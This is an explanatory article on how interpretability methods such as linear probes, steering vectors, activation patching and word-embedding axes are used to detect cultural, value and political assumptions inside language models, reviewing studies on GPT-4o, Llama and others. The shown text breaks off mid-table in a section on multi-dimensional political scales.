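# Detecting cultural assumptions and worldviews inside AI models with interpretability tools

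## What does it mean for a model to encode a cultural assumption?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Along with grammar and facts, they learn the writers' cultural assumptions, such as what counts as an ordinary breakfast or how a daughter should speak to her father. Researchers have mostly studied these assumptions by asking models questions and comparing the answers with those of people in different countries. Another approach is interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes as it produces an answer. Interpretability tools measure the numbers inside a model, and some let researchers change those numbers and see how the answer changes.

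In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green". So GPT-4o had the Japanese fact available, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. Japanese speakers of English often show the reverse effect, calling a pumpkin green when asked in English but correctly giving orange for pumpkins in America. Two exchanges are weak evidence, and Veselovsky and colleagues use them to introduce measurements on seven models.

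### Knowledge, defaults, values and worldviews

"Cultural assumption" can mean several different things, and a tool that detects one of them may miss the rest.

Knowledge about a culture is information, like the green pumpkin, that a model can produce when a prompt calls for it. Researchers usually measure it with a test set of facts or customs. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) point out in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that a high score shows knowledge of the cultures in the test but gives little indication of how the model would handle an unfamiliar one.

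A model's default culture is the one its answers or internal states resemble when the prompt doesn't name a culture. Veselovsky and colleagues wrote questions to reveal it, such as which alcoholic drink is most common "around here", with whiskey and rakı as the options. Someone who writes in Turkish presumably expects rakı, but a model can choose whiskey even if it has excellent knowledge of Turkey.

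A value orientation concerns what is good or right on a matter where societies differ. For example, *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of whether an employee should put a groundbreaking personal project ahead of helping the team meet a deadline. Here too, a model can know about an orientation without having it. It may be able to explain at length why many people would help the team, and then recommend the project.

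A worldview is a connected set of assumptions about people, authority, the sacred and what counts as a reason. The psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera sorted such assumptions into seven themes, including human nature, truth and relations between people. They cover questions as different as whether there is a god and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) turned his scheme into 42 questions with 119 possible positions and gave them to eight models. It illustrates why worldviews matter with two imaginary models that are equally helpful but differ in whether they believe people are basically good or basically selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the model that believes people are selfish advises caution and the other encourages forgiveness, although the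 user never mentioned human nature. A worldview is more than a list of opinions because its assumptions affect answers on other subjects. This also makes it much harder to show that a model has a worldview than that it has learned a single fact.

### Activations, probes, steering and patching

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes an update for a token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update to what was there already. If h_j is a token's vector after layer j and g_j is the computation that layer j performs, then

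h_j = h_(j−1) + g_j(this token's vector and all earlier tokens' vectors after layer j−1)

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, also called an internal or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, giving "orange" a higher or lower probability than "green".

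Activations in real models contain thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through the space of activations along which some property increases. The property might be political slant, or whether the text concerns Japan.

The simplest way to look for one is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations while leaving the model itself alone. The researcher collects activations from prompts with known labels, say questions that begin with "I live in Japan" and the same questions without that sentence. Training then adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b so that

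p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

comes out near 1 for the activations h in the first group and near 0 for those in the second. The expression w·h means: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The weights w are the direction, and p is the probe's estimate that the prompt belongs to the Japan group. A fair test uses prompts that played no part in the training.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two prompts that mention Japan give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two that name no country give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The weights w = (2, 0) with b = −4 separate the groups. For (3, 1), the sum is 2×3 + 0×1 − 4 = 2, which gives p = 0.88. For (5, 3), it is 6, which gives a p above 0.99. For both prompts that name no country, it is −2, which gives p = 0.12.

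Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Veselovsky and colleagues build theirs from a difference of means. Take the average activation over a set of prompts D⁺ that have the wanted property, and subtract the average over a matching set D⁻ that lack it:

v = (mean of h over D⁺) − (mean of h over D⁻)

We then replace each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the example, the two averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). With α = 1, the countryless prompt's activation moves from (1, 2) to (4, 3), where the probe gives 2×4 − 4 = 4, or p = 0.98. With α = 0.5, it moves to (2.5, 2.5), and p is 0.73. These higher scores follow from the arithmetic alone, so they are no evidence that anything interesting happened in the model. To test that, we have to check whether "green" has become more likely in the model's output.

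The probe and the steering vector also differ slightly. The probe's weights w use only the first number, whereas the steering vector v also has a second component, because the Japan prompts happened to have higher second numbers on average. If the second number tracked something incidental, such as prompt length, steering would affect that as well.

Activation patching uses an activation from one particular run instead of an average. A researcher runs the model on the question about pumpkins in Japan and saves the activation from, say, layer 20. The researcher then runs the model on the question without Japan and replaces the layer 20 activation with the saved one. In the toy example, (1, 2) becomes (5, 3). If the answer changes from orange to green, the saved activation carried enough information to change it. Repeating this at each layer shows where in the network the information affects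 the answer.

### Readable, used, held

These tools support different claims, and much confusion about "what a model really thinks" comes from mixing up these claims. The weakest claim is that information can be read from a model's activations, and this is all a successful probe establishes. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026), a study of mythological figures, explains that the probe shows that a culture label is recoverable, but not whether the model then uses it. In the toy example, the probe may have succeeded only because the word "Japan" was in half the prompts.

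Only an intervention, such as patching or steering, can show that the model uses the information. If a researcher changes an activation and the answer changes in the predicted way, then the answer depends on something in that activation. Chelombitko and colleagues add that patching shows where an intervention has an effect but does not identify the circuit responsible for the effect. In steering, a large enough push along a direction may change the output even if the model makes little use of that direction in ordinary runs.

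The strongest claim is that a model holds an assumption as part of its own outlook. Suppose a user asks for a speech by a Confucian official. To write it well, the model needs to use information about how such an official regards authority. A probe could detect that information, and a patching experiment could show that it affects the speech, but neither result would show that the model shares the official's views. Better evidence would be an assumption that appears when no one has asked for a role and that affects answers on many subjects.

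Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, in which a model believes something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps explain and predict its behaviour. This avoids the dispute over whether a language model can hold an outlook at all. The standard seems reasonable but demanding. When the researchers told their models "You are a tax accountant", the answers to the worldview questions shifted towards hierarchical authority and a human-centred view of nature. If an outlook changes with a job title, it is unclear whether it belongs to the model or to the role.

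The GPT-4o pumpkin example ranks fairly low on this scale. The exchanges show knowledge about Japan that affects the answer once the prompt names the country, and a default that looks American. They aren't evidence of a value, let alone a worldview.

### Stand-ins for culture

A probe needs labelled examples, but there are no ready-made labels for culture. Saha and colleagues describe culture broadly as the way of life that distinguishes one group from others, and such a group could be a nation or the dog lovers of one city. Researchers therefore use cultural proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for culture. Country and language are the most common proxies because they are easy to obtain, though Veselovsky and colleagues concede that language is a noisy one.

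Most studies of values borrow from cross-national surveys. The best known is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. It now covers more than 120 societies, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel summarised its results on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which go with trust and with tolerance of minorities. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion and family, to secular-rational values.

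A country's position on the map is calculated from ten survey items. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, plus two indices, one for autonomy and one for post-materialism (roughly, whether people rank freedom and participation above order and prices). Researchers average the answers within each country and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of items along which the countries differ most. The first two combinations become the map's axes. If a language model answers the same ten items, the same calculation gives it a position among the countries.

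The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede took a different approach, starting with values at work. His Values Survey Module uses 24 questions about culture to score each country on six dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Fenech-Borg and colleagues describe individualism as the degree to which a culture stresses personal achievement and individual rights over group harmony and loyalty. Power distance measures how far people near the bottom of a society take unequal power for granted.

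Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values starts from the individual. Its classic form has ten values, including self-direction, security, tradition and benevolence, arranged in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, lists his two questionnaires, Hofstede's module and the World Values Survey among the instruments that researchers have given to models.

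A model's score on one of these scales is not enough to infer its whole outlook. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models answer Hofstede's survey on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores, then compared groupings based on only some of the six dimensions with the grouping based on all six. With very few dimensions, the match was close to chance. Real survey data from those countries gave much the same result, so the poor match reflects the scales as much as the models. Researchers who find an individualism direction inside a model have therefore not yet learned anything about its assumptions on deference to authority.

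### Why asking the model is not enough

The obvious method is to give these questionnaires to a model and record its answers. Studies that do this broadly agree. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five widely used models with 107 countries and territories, and found the models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models, including Chinese and French ones. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), every model landed in the self-expression half of the map except Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931.

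The trouble starts when someone wants to know more than which half of the map a model is in. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the ten map items to twelve models, using 30 versions of the instructions. The versions differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in small details, such as whether the model was to answer as "an average person" or "a typical individual". They also repeated one version with ten random seeds, the numbers that control the chance element in a model's choice of words. For each model and question they then computed

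noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / (spread between models)

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. This was true for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored (42%). Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked whether homosexuality is justifiable in 30 different wordings, and 25 of its answers differed from its answer to the first wording.

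The ratio is a somewhat harsh measure because it adds the two kinds of noise together at full size and divides by the spread between models. A question on which all models agree can therefore look unreliable merely because the models differ little. The lean towards self-expression remained in every model they could place, so their result undermines the exact coordinates much more than the general direction. All the questions were in English, even for models built for Chinese and Arabic speakers.

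Khan and colleagues had found similar instability in five leading models of early 2025. When they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text, the answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries. They also re-examined other researchers' claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made GPT-4o choose between two countries. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

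Models also refuse to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, refused the items on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the item on national pride, so neither model could be placed on the map. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined both questionnaires in the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues. These gaps are systematic because safety training discourages opinions on the contested subjects that best separate one culture from another.

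*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) avoided refusals by rewording Hofstede's items so that every model would respond. Nguyen and Ahmad's experience suggests that rewording can make an item noisier. They first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, to get an answer out of AceGPT, and that item became the noisiest of the ten. When they restored the original wording, it was only the sixth noisiest. Even a model that answers readily may be giving the reply that its training rewarded as acceptable. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses everyday scenarios because a questionnaire item with an obvious purpose invites the socially desirable answer.

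Better questionnaires could reduce all of these problems, but they would do less to show why an answer is wrong. If a model gives an American reply to a question from Finland, it may lack information about the Finnish custom, or it may have the information and fail to use it. In the pumpkin example, the model gave the right colour when a second question named Japan, which showed that it had the information. When the second question fails too, we can't tell from the output which explanation is right. The difference matters because, as Chelombitko and colleagues note, the remedies differ. A model that lacks the information usually needs more training data, while a model that has it needs a change in how it uses that information to answer. Lopez-Sola and colleagues want researchers to look for their worldview dimensions as directions in activation space, and to steer along them, before anyone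 treats the positions models state as a guide to what they do elsewhere.

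## What did word vectors and early language models reveal about culture?

The idea that cultural outlooks have a geometry predates language models. In the 1950s the American psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as whether "dictator" is closer to smooth or to rough. Ratings on different scales overlapped heavily, and three underlying scales explained much of the variation: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. A word's position in the space formed by these scales described its connotations. Osgood later concluded that this space captures the emotional tone of words but misses much of their literal meaning (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019, *The Geometry of Culture*). His method also required living people to fill in questionnaires, whereas word vectors later let researchers estimate similar positions from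 text alone, including text from a century ago.

### Learning a vector from neighbouring words

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. The best-known algorithm for producing them, word2vec, appeared in 2013. One version goes through a large body of text, predicts the words around each word, and adjusts the vectors to make the actual neighbours more probable. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. "Doctor" and "lawyer" will have similar vectors if both often appear near "work" and "office", even if they never appear in the same sentence.

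The differences between vectors also carry meaning. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen". In vectors from Google News, Kozlowski and colleagues found that "hockey" plus "affluence" minus "poverty" lands near "lacrosse". They used this to build cultural axes:

class axis = average of (rich − poor), (luxury − cheap), (affluent − destitute), ...

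This is essentially the difference of means that researchers now use to build steering vectors. Averaging many pairs matters because each word has other meanings, as "rich" does in "rich food". An axis built from a single pair had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's class ratings. Adding pairs improved the match with diminishing returns, and the final axis used 42 pairs. Pairing the rich words with the poor words at random made the result only slightly worse.

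To place a word on the axis, we scale the vectors to length 1 and take their dot product, the same sum that a linear probe computes as w·h. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, with rich = (1, 0) and poor = (−0.28, −0.96). The difference is (1.28, 0.96). Its length is 1.6, so the axis scaled to length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). If golf is (0.96, −0.28) and boxing is (0.28, −0.96), then

golf: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × (−0.28) = 0.60

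boxing: 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × (−0.96) = −0.35

Golf falls on the rich side and boxing on the poor side. These numbers are invented, but Kozlowski and colleagues found the same order in real word vectors, with baseball and basketball near zero.

For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is called cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The same calculation works for two axes, so a researcher can measure how closely a body of text links wealth with, say, morality.

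### Human biases in web text

Psychologists measure unconscious associations with the Implicit Association Test, which records how quickly people pair concepts. Most people are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their test takes two sets of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects), and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant). Each target word w gets an association score:

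s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A d of 0 means that flowers and insects are equally pleasant on average. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the test calculates how often randomly dividing the target words would give a larger difference.

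Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors from GloVe, another embedding algorithm, which had processed 840 billion tokens of web text. They recovered every human association they tried. Five of their ten tests were:

| Association | d in people | d in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American names pleasant, African-American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
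| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because one describes people and the other describes words. For word vectors, d can't exceed 2, since the standard deviation in the divisor grows as the two sets move apart. The 1.81 means the male and female names are almost completely separated, not that web text is more than twice as biased as people.

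The vectors also contained accurate information about society. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its workers in the United States who were women in 2015. A link between "nurse" and "woman" may therefore come from prejudice, from accurate descriptions of who works as a nurse, or from both, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

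Two later papers raised other objections. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the test mixes unconscious associations with openly held ones. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that researchers find only the biases they think to test. For example, an expert in the United States might never think to check Indian surnames for caste bias. The paper proposes an algorithm that generates tests automatically. Crowd workers largely agreed that the associations it found matched human stereotypes.

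### A century of class in books

Kozlowski and colleagues studied culture in general, including associations that nobody would call a bias. They first checked their axes against a survey in which 398 people in the United States rated 59 words for class, gender and race. The words included foods, sports, occupations and first names. In a typical question, respondents rated how working class or upper class a steak is on a scale from 0 to 100.

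The correlation between the survey and the vectors was between 0.76 and 0.90 for gender, depending on the text the vectors were trained on, and between 0.53 and 0.58 for class. For race it ranged from 0.27 in Google's collection of digitised books to 0.75 in Google News. One likely reason for the low correlation in books is that "black" and "white" are also colours, so the race axis was partly a colour axis. The gender and class results support the objection about mixed associations, because similar vectors matched both reaction times and openly stated ratings.

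As a second check, Kozlowski and colleagues compared vectors from books of the 1950s with ratings that 30 college students gave in that decade, covering 349 words and 20 scales. All 20 correlations were positive and six were above 0.60, including those for kind–cruel and good–bad. The match was generally weaker on scales such as rounded–angular, where the students had put most words near the middle. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) found a similar pattern for beliefs about groups of people. Vectors ranked the most extreme beliefs almost perfectly but were much less reliable for neutral or disputed ones. This is a serious limitation for studying culture, because the method is less reliable where members of a society disagree than for associations that nearly everyone shares.

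For their main study, Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate word vectors on books from each decade between 1900 and 1999. They built seven axes: affluence, employment (owner or worker), status, education, cultivation (roughly, refinement), morality and gender. The angles between these axes changed little over the century, with one large exception. Education was only weakly linked to affluence in the 1900s, but by the 1990s it was more strongly linked to affluence than any of the other five axes were. Among words with equal cultivation, those more associated with education were slightly less associated with affluence in the first half of the century, but more associated with it by the 1990s.

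Individual words moved much more than the axes did. Their positions in adjacent decades usually correlated above 0.9, but their positions in the 1900s and the 1990s correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7. The words closest to the owner end of the employment axis included "lords", "governor" and "bishop" at the start of the century, and "speculator" and "mogul" by the end.

Some associations did not match economic facts. Affluence was slightly associated with femininity, although men earned more and controlled more wealth. Among the most affluent nouns in the 1900s were "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", and Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that upper-class women served to display their families' wealth. This seems plausible, but such explanations are easy to invent. "Patient" was among the words closest to the worker end in the 1990s, and the researchers warn against inventing a story about sick workers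 to explain this, because it might be a statistical fluke. They also limit their conclusions to a "literary public", because poor and marginalised people rarely had their words published in books.

### Value surveys as fill-in-the-blank tests

Comparing cultures with word vectors usually means training separate vectors on each culture's texts. A multilingual language model might make this unnecessary, because it learns from text in about a hundred languages. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2023) tested the multilingual models mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which learn by predicting words hidden from a sentence. mBERT and XLM learned from Wikipedia, and XLM-R learned from 2.5 terabytes of web text.

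Arora and colleagues turned items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey into sentences with a blank. A question about the importance of free time became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", with "important" and "unimportant" as the possible answers. They used machine translation to put the sentences into 13 languages and let each language stand for one country, such as Greek for Greece and Urdu for Pakistan. The score for a sentence was

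score = log P("important") − log P("unimportant")

If a model gives "important" a probability of 0.06 and "unimportant" 0.02, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Arora and colleagues then ranked the countries by model score and compared that ranking with the one from the surveys, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The models gave different answers in different languages. On the World Values Survey, between 42% and 51% of country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. On Hofstede's dimensions, at most about 10% did, partly because each comparison used only six numbers.

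The differences rarely matched those between real populations. Correlations with Hofstede's scores ranged from −0.44 to 0.38, and those with the World Values Survey from −0.38 to 0.50. None was statistically significant. Arora and colleagues describe the match as weak, but even that overstates it for Hofstede's dimensions, where half of the 18 correlations were negative. With only 13 countries, though, a correlation must reach roughly 0.56 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate match.

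The scores also differed between models. For individualism, the correlation between mBERT's and XLM's scores was −0.14, although the two models share an architecture and were both trained on Wikipedia. Small differences in training apparently changed the scores a lot.

The match with the surveys may be poor for several reasons. Arora and colleagues mention that Wikipedia's editors are not representative of their countries, and that people may express themselves differently online than in a survey. The scoring method may also contribute. If the word for "unimportant" is rare in a language, a model will tend to favour "important" whatever the sentence is about.

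The "probes" that Arora and colleagues use are sentences, not linear probes on activations. The scores come entirely from the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, so they test its predictions. As with GPT-4o's pumpkins, a low correlation doesn't show whether a model lacks the information or has it but doesn't use it.

### From fixed vectors to activations

Word2vec gives "rich" a single vector, whether the sentence is about a banker or a cake. That vector summarises how a body of text uses the word. Modern language models also start from a fixed vector for each token, which they look up in a table called the embedding matrix. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 axes in the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models. The positions of 301 words on these axes correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, so the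 geometry found in older word vectors is also present in the embedding matrix of a modern model.

The layers then take earlier words into account, so the activation for "rich" in a sentence about a banker differs from the one in a sentence about a cake. This complicates the older tests, because a word no longer has one position to measure. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version of the association test that handles this by placing the words in sentence templates.

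Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, took a similar approach with activations from two of Meta's Llama models. They put each of 360 words into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. Across 32 axes, correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. The ratings came from a US survey, so the correlations measure agreement with American associations and aren't evidence that the models represent differences between cultures.

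Unlike word2vec, a language model uses its activations to produce answers, so Kozlowski and Boutyline could steer a word's activations along one axis and ask the model to rate the word on another. The more closely two axes aligned, the more steering along one changed the ratings on the other. For example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful can also make the model more likely to call it soft. These effects on other axes were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, but the larger model also responded less to steering along the intended axis.

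## Can a probe find political and moral values inside a model?

Word-vector researchers build their axes from pairs of opposite words, such as rich and poor. Researchers who study political values have better labels, because political scientists have spent decades placing politicians on a left-right scale. A probe trained on those labels can find political information in a model's activations. But as with the Confucian official's speech, a model can have information about an outlook without sharing it.

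### Imitating 552 lawmakers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the DW-NOMINATE scores of the president and everyone who served in the United States Congress of 2019–2021, 552 people in all. Political scientists calculate these scores from voting records, so lawmakers who often vote together get similar scores. The scale runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

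Kim and colleagues asked three small chat models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b) for a statement by each lawmaker. They began each answer with "In 2019, [name] said that" and recorded the model's activations at that point, before it had generated any text.

The activations came from attention heads instead of the residual stream. An attention head is a part of a layer that collects information from earlier tokens, such as the lawmaker's name, and passes it to the current one. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needed 1,024 separate probes. Each probe predicts a lawmaker's score as θ·x, where x is the head's activation, and training looks for the weights θ that minimise

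(sum over lawmakers of (true score − θ·x)²) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The first part penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit the quirks of a few hundred people. This method is called ridge regression. Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

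The best head in each model ranked the lawmakers well, with a rank correlation of 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Most of the good heads were in the middle layers. Averaging the 32 best heads raised the correlations to between 0.864 and 0.885. Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, so Kim and colleagues call the representation linear. When they shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

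Much of a 0.85 correlation can come from party alone. Suppose Congress is split evenly and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random will have an expected rank correlation of 0.75. The heads therefore seem to carry some information about who is moderate and who is extreme within each party, but less than a correlation of 0.85 suggests.

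To check whether the probes had learned anything beyond Congress, Kim and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. This time they prompted each model for a news statement and began its answer with "[outlet] reported that". The probes' predictions correlated with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has politically balanced panels score individual articles. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna, which is good evidence that the direction is fairly general, at least within American politics.

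The direction still partly reflects who the politicians are. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) asked three models to reverse the letters of each politician's name, a task with no political content. Probes trained on those activations still reached 0.68 to 0.77, close to what party alone would give. "Left" and "right" were also easier to read from these models when the politicians were American. Probes trained on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004 reached only 0.415 to 0.667 at the best heads, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for American Congresses of about the same years, so the age of the data can't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the models saw less English text about European politicians.

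### Whose politics does the probe read?

All of these labels describe the politics of someone other than the model. If the prompt names Rand Paul, a good probe should give a conservative score, regardless of what the model would write without his name. High accuracy therefore shows that the model can recognise a political perspective, but is no evidence that the model favours one.

Kim and colleagues also ran their probes over essays that the models wrote without imitating anybody. In Mistral's essay on immigration, the reading changed from sentence to sentence, liberal where the text presented arguments for immigration and conservative where it presented arguments against. Averaged over many policy issues, the readings may have leaned conservative for Mistral, yet GPT-4o rated its essays as liberal-leaning. If the probe measured Mistral's own politics, these two results should agree. They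 may disagree because a score of zero among lawmakers need not be neutral in an essay, but that is also a reason not to read the score as the model's opinion.

Kim and colleagues then steered the models by replacing each chosen head's activation x with

x + α × σ × θ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations and α sets the strength and direction. A negative α pushes towards liberal and a positive one towards conservative. They generated 1,134 essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, and GPT-4o rated each on a seven-point scale. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum.

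When Kim and colleagues steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between the steering strength, α, and the rating was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations shows that α accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings for Llama and about 15% for the other two. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. When α was above 30 or below −30, the essays became incoherent or incomplete.

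So the models can use this information when they write. But the probe's training prompts asked for imitations of politicians, so a model that writes more conservatively after steering may just be imitating a conservative speaker. The models' essays leaned liberal even without steering, which is better evidence of what they favour and can be found without a probe.

The direction also affects only some tasks that seem political. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steered along similar directions in three other tasks. According to Nourji, the effect carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating how people would vote.

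### A partisan direction from tweets

Researchers can avoid naming the politician by using tweets. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a public dataset of 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress and recorded its activations on each one. Tam then trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat. The probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was little better than guessing in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and was 0.935 at layer 18 on tweets held out from training.

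When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, its answers were right 64.4% of the time. This accuracy can't be compared directly with the probe's AUROC, but we can roughly estimate the probe's accuracy. At layer 18, the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. By this estimate, the probe was much more accurate than the model's own answers. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisanship than its answers show.

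A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the probe learned to recognise individual members of Congress by their habits. Members tweet often and repeat themselves, and Tam doesn't mention keeping all of any one member's tweets out of training. The model had no chance to learn these habits when it classified a single tweet.

The difference between the average Republican and the average Democratic activation gave an AUROC of only 0.715. The trained probe is also a single direction and does much better, so the low score doesn't imply that partisanship has several dimensions, although Tam takes it as a sign that it does. A difference of means ignores how much activations vary within each party, whereas training lets the probe discount variation unrelated to party.

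Tam intervened on this direction while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. In one condition, steering pushed the activations left or right by 15 to 30% of their length. In another, called ablation, Tam removed the partisan component. If w is the direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces h with

h − (h·w)w

so that the probe's direction no longer distinguishes the activation from any other.

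Pushing the model left or right reversed some of its answers. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for more equitable coverage when pushed left, but when pushed right it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and invented a quotation from Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. In other cases, only the style and sources changed. The model opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions, quoting a Democratic senator when pushed left and citing medical associations when pushed right. Pushing the model also changed its answers to questions that aren't obviously political. When asked for the best places to move to, it listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cheaper cities such as Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right.

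These examples show that the direction can influence an answer, but Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 completions changed in the expected way. Ablation, which removes the direction, is more relevant to finding out what a model favours, because its answers should become neutral if its own lean lies along that direction. The answer to a prompt about Bernie Sanders did become neutral. But the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative framing, calling it a step back for patient care, and its answer on Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread over other directions or return in later layers. The published examples omit the model's completions without any intervention, so it's unclear what ablation changed.

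Tam used a sparse autoencoder to see what the direction consists of. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five looked like political talking points. For example, the 30 tweets that most activated one feature were all by Democrats and about voting rights and democracy. Another feature responded to angry language from both parties. This fits the steering results, in which the direction seemed to combine topics, style and typical sources.

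Tam goes further and argues that the model infers its user's politics and reflects them back. The experiments support only parts of this claim. They show that Llama can extract partisanship from a politician's tweet, and that a researcher can change its answers by shifting its activations along the direction. They don't test whether an ordinary user's messages would shift the activations far enough to have the same effect.

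### Four versions of left and right

A single direction also assumes that left and right are one thing. France's National Front is a familiar counterexample, since people usually call it far right although it has supported left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore split the scale into four:

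| Dimension | Left | Right | Example topics |
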